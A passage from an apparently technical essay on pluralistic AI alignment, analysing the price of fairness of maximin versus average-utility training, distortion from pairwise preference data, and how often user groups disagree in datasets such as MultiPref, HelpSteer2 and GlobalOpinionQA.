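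In the topic example, the minority cares nine times as much about topic B as the majority does, so the average-satisfaction model follows the minority's preference on that topic until the majority exceeds 90% of users. At 95/5 it follows the majority on topic B too, and maximin alignment then gives 5.3% lower average satisfaction. The loss was the same at that split when a single compromise answer was worth 0.9 to both groups. Dividing the topics between the groups is also a compromise, but it is made across many prompts instead of within one answer.

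The cost of maximin can also rise when groups care more about some prompts than others. Suppose two groups disagree on only 5% of prompts, but those prompts carry half of the total weight for both groups. With an 80/20 split, the cost is 16.7%, the same as if they disagreed on half of all prompts. If both groups weighted all prompts equally, it would be 1.5%. A developer who measures a low rate of disagreement therefore can't conclude that the cost will be low without knowing what the disagreements are about.

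### Three patterns of disagreement

In one pattern, the groups care about different features of an answer. This was true of the two topics, and of the film reviewers, where one group wanted positive reviews and the other wanted short ones. Each group can have most of what it wants without taking much from the other, so little is lost by using maximin alignment.

When groups rank the responses alike and differ only in how strongly they feel, both kinds of training give the response that everybody prefers, so the cost of maximin alignment is zero however unequal the strengths are. Real groups rarely agree this completely. They might want the same features but weight them differently, so they disagree when those features favor different responses. For example, two people can both want a kidney to go to whoever has waited longer and to whoever would gain more years of life, but choose differently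 when those are different patients.

The cost of maximin alignment is high when two groups have opposite and equally strong preferences about the same feature, as when one group wants long answers exactly as much as the other wants short ones. Neither group can give up something it cares little about in exchange for something it cares about more. Unless a good compromise exists, the cost is the full amount from the two-group model.

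*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* estimates how much weight each person puts on each feature in four sets of human choices. People choosing between kidney patients, or between recipients of donated food, mostly agreed on which direction was better for each feature but differed on how much the feature mattered. People judging trolley problems or chatbot responses often disagreed about which direction was better.

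The paper also calculated how much total welfare a model would lose, compared with the best achievable, if it settled each case by copying a randomly chosen participant. The loss was 15.7% for kidneys, 26.0% for chatbot responses, 31.0% for food donations and 41.8% for trolley problems. These figures don't measure the welfare lost under maximin, because copying a random person isn't maximin. But they suggest that agreeing on direction isn't enough to keep the loss from conflict small, since the food donation participants mostly agreed on direction and their loss was still larger than the chatbot annotators'. This is weak evidence, because there were only 19 food donation participants, with 45 choices each. The losses followed the average size of the majority more closely, and were smaller when the typical vote was more lopsided.

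### What a choice leaves out

To tell these patterns apart, a developer needs to know how strongly people feel, but a choice between two responses records only which one they picked. In an example adapted from *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025), 70% of users prefer response X by 1 point and 30% prefer response Y by 4 points. Averaged over all users, Y is better by half a point. But under the Bradley-Terry model, X wins 51.7% of the pooled comparisons, so the reward model scores X higher.

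If the 30% preferred Y by 10 points instead of 4, Y's average lead would grow to 2.3 points, but X would still win 51.2% of comparisons. The 30% already pick Y nearly every time, so a stronger preference would barely change their choices.

Aouad and colleagues also worked out how the pooled reward model weights different people, assuming utilities are linear in the features of a response and the differences between compared responses follow a normal distribution. Each person's weight is the average variance of their choices, which is 0.25 for someone split evenly between two responses and about 0.01 for someone who picks the same one 99% of the time. So people who feel strongly get less weight, and making their preferences ten times stronger gives them far less than ten times the influence.

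Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that two populations with different average welfare can produce identical choice data, even for a single prompt with two responses. The only exception is when the probability of choosing a response rises linearly with the difference in utility, which it doesn't in the Bradley-Terry model.

### How much average satisfaction can be lost

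Choices carry some information about strength of preference, because people choose less consistently when the difference in utility is small. Their consistency also depends on $\beta$, which multiplies the utility gap between the two responses in the Bradley-Terry formula. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one that sets the KL penalty in RLHF.) Each person's utilities run from 0 to 1. When $\beta$ is small, people often pick the response they like less, but when it is large, they nearly always pick the one they like more, even if their preference is slight.

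If the weights in the original example are differences in utility, then on a topic B prompt the majority prefers its answer by 0.1 and the minority prefers the opposite answer by 0.9. The minority's answer is better for the average user. With $\beta = 1$, it wins 52.2% of the pooled comparisons, so the data favor the better answer. With $\beta = 5$, the two answers are almost exactly tied, and with $\beta = 10$, the majority's answer wins 58.5%. More reliable choices make the pooled data worse here because members of the majority pick their own answer 52% of the time with $\beta = 1$ but 73% of the time with $\beta = 10$. The minority feels more strongly, but it has only 20% of users, which limits its effect on the pooled data even if its members always pick their own answer.

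Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much damage this can do. They define the distortion of a training method as a worst-case ratio, taken over all possible populations:

$$\text{distortion} = \max_{\text{populations}} \; \frac{\text{highest achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility of the trained model}}$$

A distortion of 1 means that the method always finds the best model for the average user. A distortion of 2 means that it might deliver only half of what was possible. Gölz and colleagues proved that if each user supplies one comparison, and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

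$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\beta}+1}{e^{\beta}-1}.$$

This limit holds even with infinitely many users.

| $\beta$ | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest possible distortion | Share of the best average utility that a method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 43% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 39% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 20% |

The proof builds a population in which a small minority cares a lot and everyone else cares very little. With $\beta = 5$, suppose about 4.8% of users value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 95.2% value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.02. Every pair of responses then splits the population evenly. The special response is worth about 0.048 to the average user and any other is worth about 0.019, so the special one is about 2.5 times as good. But the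 data look the same whichever response is special, so no method can do better than guessing.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion. It trains a model whose responses win or tie against any other model's in comparisons across the whole population. When $\beta$ is large, ordinary RLHF has a distortion of at least about $\beta$, which is twice the minimum. Limiting how far the model can move from its starting point can make the distortion grow exponentially with $\beta$. The reward model fits the most frequently compared responses best and can rank the others in the wrong order. If it does, and the limit leaves only those others within reach, training picks the wrong one.

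Distortion and the price of fairness are both losses measured from the highest achievable average satisfaction. The price of fairness is the loss from choosing maximin, even with full knowledge of everyone's preferences, while distortion is the loss from not knowing how strong those preferences are. For two groups, the price of fairness is always below 50%, but in the table, the loss from distortion can reach 61% at $\beta = 5$. In the worst case, a developer who tries to maximise average satisfaction without knowing the strength of preferences can therefore reduce it more than maximin would.

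The worst case, in which a minority with strong preferences faces a majority with weak ones, might be rare. *Algorithmic Impact* reports that this pattern, which also produces the worst outcomes for copying a random participant, didn't generally arise in its four datasets. Gölz and colleagues call 2.34 a reasonable worst-case guarantee.

### Recovering strength from richer data

One remedy is to ask the same person the same question several times, since someone who barely cares will sometimes switch answers. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculated how many repeats it takes to rank AI models by average utility. If the two closest models differ by $\Delta$ in average utility, the maximum number of repeats the best methods need is proportional to $\log(1/\Delta)$. Estimating each person's utilities and averaging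 them needs at least on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ repeats. One of their methods varies the number of repeats at random and needs a fixed number on average, however small $\Delta$ is.

Current data fall short of even this. Aiyer and Shao note that a public chatbot leaderboard had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each, and the questions varied. Their result also assumes that a person's repeated answers are independent, but people may remember what they said last time. Still, participants in the kidney data who saw an identical question again answered differently 6.9% of the time.

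Response times are another clue to strength of preference, because people tend to decide faster when they strongly prefer one option. *ResponseRank* (2025) reviews evidence that response times often correlate with the utility differences that models infer from choices alone.

The sign estimator, proposed by Aouad and colleagues, needs no extra data. Standard reward learning adjusts the scores to match how often each response wins. The sign estimator adjusts them only so that the higher-scoring response is the one more people pick. It ignores the size of the win, which causes errors in the standard method when preferences vary.

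The response that most people pick also has the higher average utility if preferences are symmetric. This means that for every person who likes a response more than average by some amount, another likes it less than average by the same amount, so the strong feelings on each side cancel out.

Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, using GPT-4o-mini to imitate respondents to a long survey. Standard reward learning disagreed with the ranking by true average utility on about 12% of response pairs, and the sign estimator disagreed on about 8%. The sign estimator also did better than sorting people into two, three or five clusters and fitting a reward model to each. The simulated population didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, so the estimator can still work with some departure from it.

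For two groups, however, symmetry holds only if they are the same size. In the 70/30 example, the sign estimator would pick X, which is worse for the average user. On topic B, it would choose correctly with $\beta = 1$, when the minority's answer wins most comparisons, but wrongly with $\beta = 10$, when the majority's answer wins most of them. The estimator works better when tastes are spread evenly around an average than when the population is split into a large group and a small one. It also estimates only the average, so it can't show how satisfied the minority is.

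### Can strengths be compared between people?

All of these results put different people's preferences on one scale. Gölz and colleagues let every user's utilities run from 0 to 1 and give everyone the same $\beta$. The second assumption matters a lot because choices depend only on $\beta$ multiplied by the difference in utility. A person with a $\beta$ of 10 who prefers a response by 0.1 picks it 73% of the time, and so does a person with a $\beta$ of 1 who prefers it by 1. We therefore can't tell a decisive person with little at stake from a hesitant person with a lot at stake by looking at their choices. Response times have the same weakness, since some people simply answer faster than others.

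A sceptic might say that strengths of preference can't be compared between people, so it is meaningless to set the minority's 0.18 on topic B against the majority's 0.08. Defenders of average utility often cite a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It shows that if a social preference obeys the standard axioms of expected utility and is indifferent whenever every individual is, it must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, and choosing them requires the comparison between people that the sceptic doubts is possible.

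Maximin also depends on comparing people's levels of utility, as Sen pointed out, and it can need more information about strength of preference than averaging does. Halpern and colleagues imagine one response that gives everybody a utility of 2 and another that gives half the population 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but an egalitarian prefers the first. Yet if each person makes only one comparison, an evenly divided population with strong preferences produces the same 50/50 result as a population that doesn't care.

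A second comparison per person can separate these cases, because people with strong feelings will answer more consistently than indifferent people. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) proves a version of this for voters whose utilities are linear in known features of the options. In this setting, one comparison per voter is enough to maximise average welfare, but goals that account for inequality require either two comparisons or one in which voters also grade how much better their choice is.

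Suppose, in the topic example, that a developer decides the minority cares half as much about everything as the majority does, and halves its satisfaction figures. The average-satisfaction model still divides the topics, though only just. But the minority's satisfaction now appears to be 0.45, compared with 0.9 for the majority, so maximin gives the minority its way on about half of topic A as well. The majority's satisfaction falls to 0.47 and the price of fairness rises from zero to about 42%, even though nobody's choices have changed. Cutting the minority's figures gives it less weight in the average but makes maximin favor it more.

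So the objection applies to both objectives and gives no reason to prefer maximin. It also applies to giving everyone one vote, because that treats all preferences as equally strong. A developer has to pick a scale and should check whether a different one would change the answer.

Some conclusions don't depend on the scale. In the topic example, both groups prefer dividing the topics, which gives each group 0.9, to having the assistant alternate between their favourite answers on every prompt, which gives each 0.5. A developer can work this out by knowing only which topic matters more to each group, without comparing one group's strength of preference with the other's.

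## How often groups disagree in general-purpose preference data

Estimating the contested share $d$ for real groups requires people from both groups to judge the same pairs of responses. It also requires enough judgements to distinguish differences between the groups from ordinary variation among individuals. Few public datasets meet both conditions.

### Separating group conflict from individual disagreement

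Suppose a fraction $a$ of one group prefers response 1 to response 2, and a fraction $b$ of the other group does. If we pick one person at random from each group, they disagree with probability

$$a(1-b) + b(1-a).$$

This raw rate is a poor measure of conflict between groups because it can be high even when the groups are identical. If both groups split 60/40, two people from different groups disagree 48% of the time, and so do two people from the same group.

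The remedy is to subtract the disagreement within the groups. Two random members of the first group disagree with probability $2a(1-a)$, and two random members of the second with probability $2b(1-b)$. The average of these is $a(1-a) + b(1-b)$, and subtracting it leaves

$$a(1-b) + b(1-a) - a(1-a) - b(1-b) = (a-b)^2.$$

Suppose 90% of the first group and 60% of the second prefer response 1 ($a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.6$). Two people from different groups then disagree 42% of the time. Two people from the same group disagree 18% of the time in the first group and 48% in the second, which averages 33%. So only 9 of the 42 points come from the difference between the groups. Most people in both groups prefer response 1, so this comparison is not a majority reversal, where most of one group picks one response and most of the other group picks the other.

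Statisticians often measure the gap between two groups by the total-variation distance, which here is $|a-b|$, or 30 points in the example. It is the smallest fraction of one group that would have to switch for the two groups to match. The excess disagreement is the square of this distance, so a 10-point gap produces only 1 point of excess. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) measures disagreement on a single item by the variance $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of people who give one of two labels. It uses the absolute difference to score a language model's prediction of that share, rather than to compare groups.

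### The measure that the cost depends on

The cost of maximin depends on majority reversals. Suppose each person gets 1 from the response they prefer and 0 from the other. Response 1 then gives the first group an average of $a$ and the second group $b$, while response 2 gives them $1-a$ and $1-b$. If $a$ and $b$ are both above one half, response 1 is better for both groups. The groups conflict only when one share is above one half and the other is below it. So $d$ is the rate of majority reversals, and none of the other measures can replace it. The comparison with $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.6$ has a gap of 30 points but adds nothing to $d$, while one with $a = 0.55$ and $b = 0.45$ has a gap of only 10 points but is a reversal.

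That second comparison hardly matters, though. If response 2 is given instead of response 1, the first group loses $2a-1$ and the second gains $1-2b$. Both figures are 0.1 when $a$ is 0.55 and $b$ is 0.45, compared with 1 when the groups are directly opposed. Their average is $a-b$, which is the total-variation distance, so the best input to the cost calculation is the rate of majority reversals with each one weighted by $|a-b|$. If two groups reverse on 10% of comparisons with a typical gap of 40 percentage points, the effective contested share is 4%.

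(There is a complication when one group is more divided internally than the other. With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.6$, both kinds of training give response 1, which leaves the second group at 0.6. Maximin treats that as a shortfall and may make up for it by giving the second group more than half of the contested prompts. If it gives the second group all of them, the drop in average satisfaction is double what an even division would cause. A developer can avoid this by comparing each group's satisfaction with the best that group could have had.)

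### Small panels exaggerate conflict

Most preference datasets have five raters or fewer for each comparison, so a researcher sees only a small sample of each group. The majority of three people is often different from the majority of the group they come from. Suppose two groups are identical, and 70% of each prefers response 1. The true rate of reversals is zero, but the majorities in the two samples will often point in opposite directions:

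| Raters from each group | Chance of an apparent reversal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 42% |
| 3 | 34% |
| 5 | 27% |
| 25 | 3% |

Excess disagreement is how often pairs of people from different groups disagree, minus how often pairs from the same group do. Researchers can estimate it even with only two raters from each group, because the sampling errors average out over many comparisons.

Excess disagreement also puts an upper bound on the cost. The average gap between two groups is at most the square root of the average squared gap. If the excess averages 1 point across a dataset, the average gap is at most 10 points, so the effective contested share is at most 10%. A developer with two raters from each group and several thousand comparisons could therefore rule out a large $d$ without knowing which comparisons are reversals.

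### Experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref

MultiPref is one of the few datasets that allow this kind of calculation. It has 10,461 comparisons between responses from six models, mostly to requests from real users. Two crowdworkers and two screened domain experts judged each comparison on a five-point scale. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) treated the experts and the crowdworkers as two groups and checked how often they chose different winners.

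The two experts on a comparison disagreed 50.1% of the time. Because each group has only two people, there is often no majority, and the result depends on how the researcher breaks ties. Jha's main analysis avoids this by keeping only the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these, and on a further 14.4%, one pair called a tie and the other didn't. When Jha used all the comparisons and tried different rules for breaking ties, the rate of opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%. In MT-Bench, a smaller dataset, the benchmark's authors and some recruited experts chose opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparisons.

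Jha regards 9.2% as a floor, because the comparisons with unanimous pairs are probably the easier ones. However, the figure doesn't establish that experts and crowdworkers want different things, since chance alone could produce one like it. If the two groups were identical and both split 82/18 on every comparison, the pairs would contradict each other in about 9% of the comparisons where both pairs were unanimous. Two members of the same group would disagree 30% of the time, which is less often than the real experts did (although some of the experts' disagreements involved ties).

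The same data could show whether the experts and crowdworkers really conflict. Four raters can split two against two in three ways, and only one of these puts the two experts against the two crowdworkers. If being an expert made no difference, a third of the even splits would be of this kind. A much larger share would be evidence of real conflict. Jha's analysis doesn't include this check.

There is some indirect evidence that the groups differ. Jha had three language models judge the same comparisons, and all three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by between 3.7 and 6.9 percentage points. If the groups were identical, the models should have agreed with both equally. Jha first attributed the gap to noisier labels from the experts, but if that were the cause, the gap should have been largest for the most consistent model, and that model had the smallest. So the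 groups probably do differ, but they could differ in how large their majorities are and only rarely in which response the majority prefers.

The experts and the crowdworkers also ranked the six models in the same order. This doesn't show that $d$ is close to zero, because a ranking averages over thousands of comparisons, and reversals that favour a model cancel out reversals that hurt it. An assistant answers one prompt at a time, so it still faces the conflict on each prompt. Jha also points out that the six models were fairly far apart. Switching groups moved a model's win rate by about 2 percentage points, and Jha calculates that a shift of that size would almost certainly change the order somewhere in a ranking of twenty models.

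### Datasets with disagreement but no groups

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied disagreement between individuals in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 12,000 comparisons with three to five raters each. They counted a comparison as diverging if the raters disagreed about which response was better, leaving out cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. In 11% of MultiPref comparisons and 15% of HelpSteer2 comparisons, at least one rater thought one response was significantly better and at least one thought the other was.

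These figures put a rough cap on $d$. If two groups were strongly opposed on a comparison and both were well represented among its raters, the raters would nearly always disagree. So such groups can't be strongly opposed on much more than 24% of comparisons in HelpSteer2 or 39% in MultiPref. The true figure is probably much lower, since most disagreements between individuals need not reflect a disagreement between groups.

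Zhang, Wang and colleagues sorted a sample of diverging comparisons by hand, allowing more than one cause for each. The most common cause was response length, which played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Formatting played a part in 20% and 32%, and prompts that could reasonably mean two things in 20% and 22%. Errors in the responses, which raters can miss or weigh differently, appeared in 14% and 24%. If a taste for short or long answers is equally common in two groups, then $a = b$ and it adds nothing to $d$, though it still limits how satisfied either group can be with a single model.

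It isn't possible to check this in HelpSteer2. Jha tried to compare groups there and found that the public release doesn't identify the raters.

Two other datasets record who the raters are, but neither directly measures how often groups disagree about which of two responses is better. PRISM contains conversations between 1,500 people and various language models. As Jha notes, each conversation belongs to a single participant, so no two people judged the same pair of responses, and neither $a$ nor $b$ can be estimated for any comparison. In the smaller version of DICES, about a hundred raters of known age, gender, race and education judged all 350 conversations, which is enough to estimate a group's judgments with reasonable accuracy. However, they judged whether each conversation was safe, and two groups can disagree about whether an answer is safe while agreeing that it is better than the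 alternative.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. The raters were often split almost evenly. Such requests are common, as the researchers classed three quarters of about 35,000 real chatbot requests as having more than one good answer. But they found that responses that divide people often have similar average ratings, so many of these splits may be between two responses that most people would be happy with, which would make the stakes low.

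| Dataset | Raters per item | Groups a researcher can compare | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4 | Experts and crowdworkers | Opposite winners on 9.2% of unanimous comparisons |
| HelpSteer2 | 3 to 5 | None | Individuals diverge on 24% of comparisons |
| PRISM | 1 | Demographic groups, but never on the same item | No disagreement rate for shared items |
| DICES (smaller version) | About 100 | Demographic groups | Judgements of safety, with no choice between responses |
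| Infinity-Chat (Jiang and colleagues) | 25 | None | Frequent near-even splits on open-ended requests |

Only MultiPref gives a rate of majority reversals between groups. Its groups, experts and crowdworkers, differ in how the researchers recruited them, and they probably disagree less than groups such as religious and secular users would.

### How much demographic groups explain

People of different ages seem to prefer different assistants. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the US and the UK, who each chatted with two anonymous models at once and said which they preferred. Among the 28 models tested, a model's rank differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places across age groups, 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans aged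 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In the UK, it fell from second to tenth.

A difference of a few places on a crowded leaderboard may not reflect much disagreement. Jha's six models spanned about 20 points in win rate. If 28 models were evenly spaced over the same range, neighbours would be about 0.75 points apart, and moving 2.8 places would take a change of about 2 points. The 28 models may well be more spread out, however. Participants also chose their own topics, so part of the difference between age groups could come from older and younger people asking about different things.

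Another way to describe a group difference is by how much of the variation between individuals it explains. For two groups of equal size, this is

$$\frac{(a-b)^2}{4s(1-s)},$$

where $s$ is the average of $a$ and $b$. With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.6$, knowing which group people belong to explains 12% of the variation in their choices.

Real figures can be this low even for questions with an obvious link to identity. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that Americans' political views explain about 10% of the variation in their attitudes to gender roles and about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks. These figures come from survey answers, and political views might explain more or less of the variation in preferences between chatbot responses.

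Majorities can reverse between groups even when group membership explains little of the variation. If two equal groups answer a yes-or-no question that divides the population evenly, group membership explains about 10% of the variation when the groups split 66/34 and 34/66, and about 1.5% when they split 56/44 and 44/56. The majority reverses in both cases. But if three quarters of the population give the same answer, 10% means that about 89% of one group and 61% of the other give it, so both groups have the same majority. Whether a modest group difference adds to $d$ therefore depends on how evenly the whole population is split.

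The same benchmark found that language models greatly exaggerate these differences when they answer as survey respondents. Political views explained 60–69% of the variation in the models' answers about gender roles and up to 67% in their answers about banks. Researchers often use language models to simulate groups of users, as Chakraborty and colleagues did with GPT-4. Groups simulated from demographic descriptions could disagree far more than real groups do, which would make the downsides of maximin look larger than they are.

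In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether demographics help predict what an individual will think. They combined five datasets in which people rated texts for qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and safety, including the smaller version of DICES. They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict each person's ratings. Some versions were given only the text, others were also given the rater's age, gender, race and education, and others were given the text and the rater's ID number.

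For raters who had appeared in the training data, demographics improved the predictions a little and identification numbers improved them much more. Using both was not substantially better than using the identification number alone. For new raters, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues traced the improvement from demographics mainly to raters with a unique combination of attributes, which identified them individually.

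This suggests that most stable differences in taste are between individuals and don't follow the usual demographic groups. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model can fail to learn a pattern that exists, especially from a few hundred raters. The result also covers ratings of texts, and choices between an assistant's responses could follow demographics more closely. But if it holds for those choices too, two groups defined by age or gender would have a small $d$, and a developer would have to define groups by their tastes or values to find a large one.

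### Benchmarks that keep only the disagreements

Some datasets for testing alignment methods have a very high $d$ because their creators removed the comparisons on which everyone agrees. UltraFeedback contains about 64,000 pairs of responses with separate scores for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) turned it into the benchmark UltraFeedback-P by inventing users who each care about one score. In the two-user version, one user always prefers the more helpful response and the other always prefers the more honest one.

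They then deleted every pair on which the two users agreed or either was indifferent. About 4,000 pairs remained, roughly 6% of the data, so the filter raised the share of pairs on which the users were opposed from about 6% to 100%. If one user stood for 80% of the population, the price of fairness in the two-group model would be about 2% before the filter and 37.5% after it. In the four-user version, they dropped pairs on which all four users agreed and then, for each user, pairs in which that user scored both responses equally. That left about 7,500 pairs per user, or 12% of the original number.

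Poddar and colleagues did this because they wanted to test whether their method could learn conflicting preferences, and pairs on which everyone agrees don't help with that. They built a smaller dataset about pets in the same way. Both invented groups like birds best and rabbits least, and they differ only over cats and dogs, so they disagree on one of the six possible comparisons. They made a full version of the dataset and a "divergent" version that contains only comparisons of cats with dogs.

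*CoPL* (2025) proposes another personalisation method and tests it on the four-user version of the filtered data, partly because that version leaves room for some agreement between groups. Measuring the cost of maximin on the two-user version would give the cost for directly opposed groups, whatever the original data were like. Even the 6% from the unfiltered data doesn't measure human disagreement, because the users are invented and a language model supplied the scores.

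Filters can also remove disagreement from a dataset. Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out that the original release of HelpSteer2 left out comparisons with high disagreement between raters, which they had to restore in order to study them. A developer who estimated $d$ from that release would have got too low a figure.

### How sampling can hide conflict

Even unfiltered data can understate conflict. Raters can choose only among the responses that the developer shows them. If all the responses take the same side, raters who prefer the other side can't express that preference.

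Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, describe a user who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, religious and secular raters may both choose the kindest one, and the data will then show agreement even though the two groups wanted different replies.

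To find out how common this is, the researchers had 21 language models answer everyday prompts and used GPT-4o to classify the answers along two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion, family and authority, to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values. In their own five-country survey, people's choices between responses varied widely along both dimensions, but the models' answers mostly didn't. When a model wrote four candidate answers to a prompt in the usual way, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time, and at least one reflected survival values 30% of the time.

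This limits how much conflict the data can reveal. Four candidates make six pairs. If one candidate is traditional, three of those pairs offer a choice between a traditional response and another kind, and if two are, four pairs do. So at most two thirds of the pairs in 15% of the sets, or 10% of all pairs, offer that choice. Even if two groups disagreed about traditional values on every prompt, at most 10% of the comparisons collected this way would show it.

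Using several models doesn't help much, because they tend to write similar things. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers fell into two clusters, a large one that described time as a river and a small one that described it as a weaver.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues got more varied responses by instructing one model to write four at once that "represent diverse values", without naming any values. The share of sets of four with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response rose from 30% to 53%. They call the method negatively correlated sampling, because a response of one kind makes another of the same kind less likely.

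They then tested whether the choice of candidates affects what a model can learn. For about 6,000 PRISM prompts, they prepared three sets of candidates: ordinary samples from one Llama model, the original PRISM responses from 21 models, and deliberately varied responses from the same Llama model. A GPT-4o judge simulated a rater with a fixed set of values, such as traditional ones, and always chose the candidate that best fitted those values. The researchers used these choices to steer two Llama models, either by fine-tuning or by putting examples in the prompt. The judge then compared the steered models' answers with the original models' answers. A win rate of 50% means the steering made no difference.

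With ordinary candidates, most win rates for the fine-tuned models stayed fairly close to 50%, even when the candidates came from 21 models. With varied candidates, they rose to around 70–90%. For instance, when the researchers used DPO to train the smaller Llama model towards traditional values, its win rate was 49% with ordinary samples from one model, 56% with the PRISM responses and 81% with varied candidates. The gains were smaller for secular-rational values, where fine-tuning on varied candidates gave win rates of only 55–70%, probably because the original model already leaned towards those values.

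This experiment used no human choices, so it doesn't measure how often people disagree. It shows that training can fail to pick up even a perfectly consistent preference when the candidate responses are ordinary. A developer who applied maximin to such data could find that average satisfaction hardly fell, but the minority would also gain almost nothing, because the maximin model would be nearly the same as the average-satisfaction model.

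The Community Alignment dataset has 233,319 comparisons of varied candidate responses, made by 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 of its prompts, and the dataset records their age, gender, ethnicity, education and politics. This makes it a better source than MultiPref for estimating $d$ between demographic groups. Splitting ten people into two groups of five would still produce many false reversals, so a researcher should start from excess disagreement. The resulting $d$ would describe conflict over responses a model could write if asked, which is probably greater than conflict over what it writes by default.

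### A plausible range for the contested share

For everyday requests and ordinary candidates, these data are compatible with a $d$ between about zero and 10%. The upper end comes from taking MultiPref's 9.2% at face value, and the lower end from assuming that it is all noise. Weighting each reversal by the gap between the groups would lower the effective figure further. If $d$ is 10% and 80% of users are in the majority, the price of fairness in the two-group model is 3.1%.

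The true rate of disagreement could be much higher for groups that differ in their values. Suppose two groups want responses with opposite values on 20% of prompts, but only one in ten pairs of candidate responses offers that choice. The groups would then conflict over values in only 2% of comparisons. With an 80/20 split between the groups, a developer relying on these comparisons would estimate the cost of maximin alignment at 0.6%, but it would be about 6% for a model able to write both kinds of response.

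The range also depends on which groups the researcher compares and what those groups ask about. Health, sport, technology and cooking were among the most common topics in the conversations that Petrova and colleagues collected, and most groups have little reason to want opposite answers about them. Average disagreement over all requests can therefore be low even if two groups are opposed on nearly every question about religion or abortion.

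## How opposed groups are on political and moral questions

Most people would expect maximin alignment to require the largest trade-offs on political and moral questions. This is true only if the majorities of two groups want opposite answers and no other answer is acceptable to both groups. Opinion surveys can show whether the majorities are opposed, but experiments in which people judge actual text are needed to show whether both groups would accept another answer.

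### Differences between countries

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen et al., 2023) collects 2,556 multiple-choice questions from two international surveys, with the percentage of people in each country who chose each option. Most questions in this dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, are about politics or particular countries and regions, so it should be a good place to look for conflict.

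One question is whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. Among Americans, 41.2% chose the economy, compared with 48.7% of Turks and 83.1% of Russians. The American and Russian shares differ by 42 percentage points, and if everyone else chose democracy, the majorities in those two countries disagree.

Suppose an assistant had to side with one answer or the other, and each user got 1 when it took their side and 0 when it didn't. Maximin would alternate between the two answers, which gives both countries an average of 0.5. The cost of doing so depends heavily on which country has more users:

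| Users | Best answer for the average user | Average satisfaction with that answer | Average satisfaction under maximin | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% American, 20% Russian | Democracy | 0.504 | 0.5 | 0.8% |
| Half and half | Economy | 0.621 | 0.5 | 19.5% |
| 20% American, 80% Russian | Economy | 0.747 | 0.5 | 33.1% |

Americans are so divided on this question that siding with their majority satisfies only 59% of them, and they lose little when the assistant stops doing it. Russians are much more united. A majority reversal is therefore expensive when the larger group is united and nearly free when it is split. (In the last row, the cost would fall to about 14% if the developer compared each country with the best it could have had, because no single answer could have given Americans more than 0.59.)

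Sampling error can change a count of reversals. Turkey's majority for democracy is only 1.3 points above one half, and the sampling error for a sample of 1,000 people is about three points. Another survey could easily put Turkey below one half, like Russia.

Other questions divide countries less than their reputations suggest. In a survey, about 31% of Americans and 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. When Durmus and colleagues asked a language model how someone from Russia would answer, it gave that option a probability of 74%. A developer who used the model to stand in for Russian users would have overestimated how much they disagree with Americans on this question.

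None of this gives a reversal rate for the whole dataset. Durmus and colleagues compare groups' answers by the Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two sets of percentages are but not whether more than half of one group chose an answer that less than half of the other did. They released the data, so anyone could count the reversals question by question.

### Democrats and Republicans

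*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) introduces OpinionQA, a similar dataset for the United States. It has 1,498 questions from 15 Pew Research Center surveys run between 2017 and 2021, with separate answers for 60 demographic groups. Most of the options form a scale, such as "a great deal" to "not at all", so the paper measures the gap between groups by the Wasserstein distance, which treats a move to the next option as smaller than a move across the whole scale. This distance doesn't identify reversals either.

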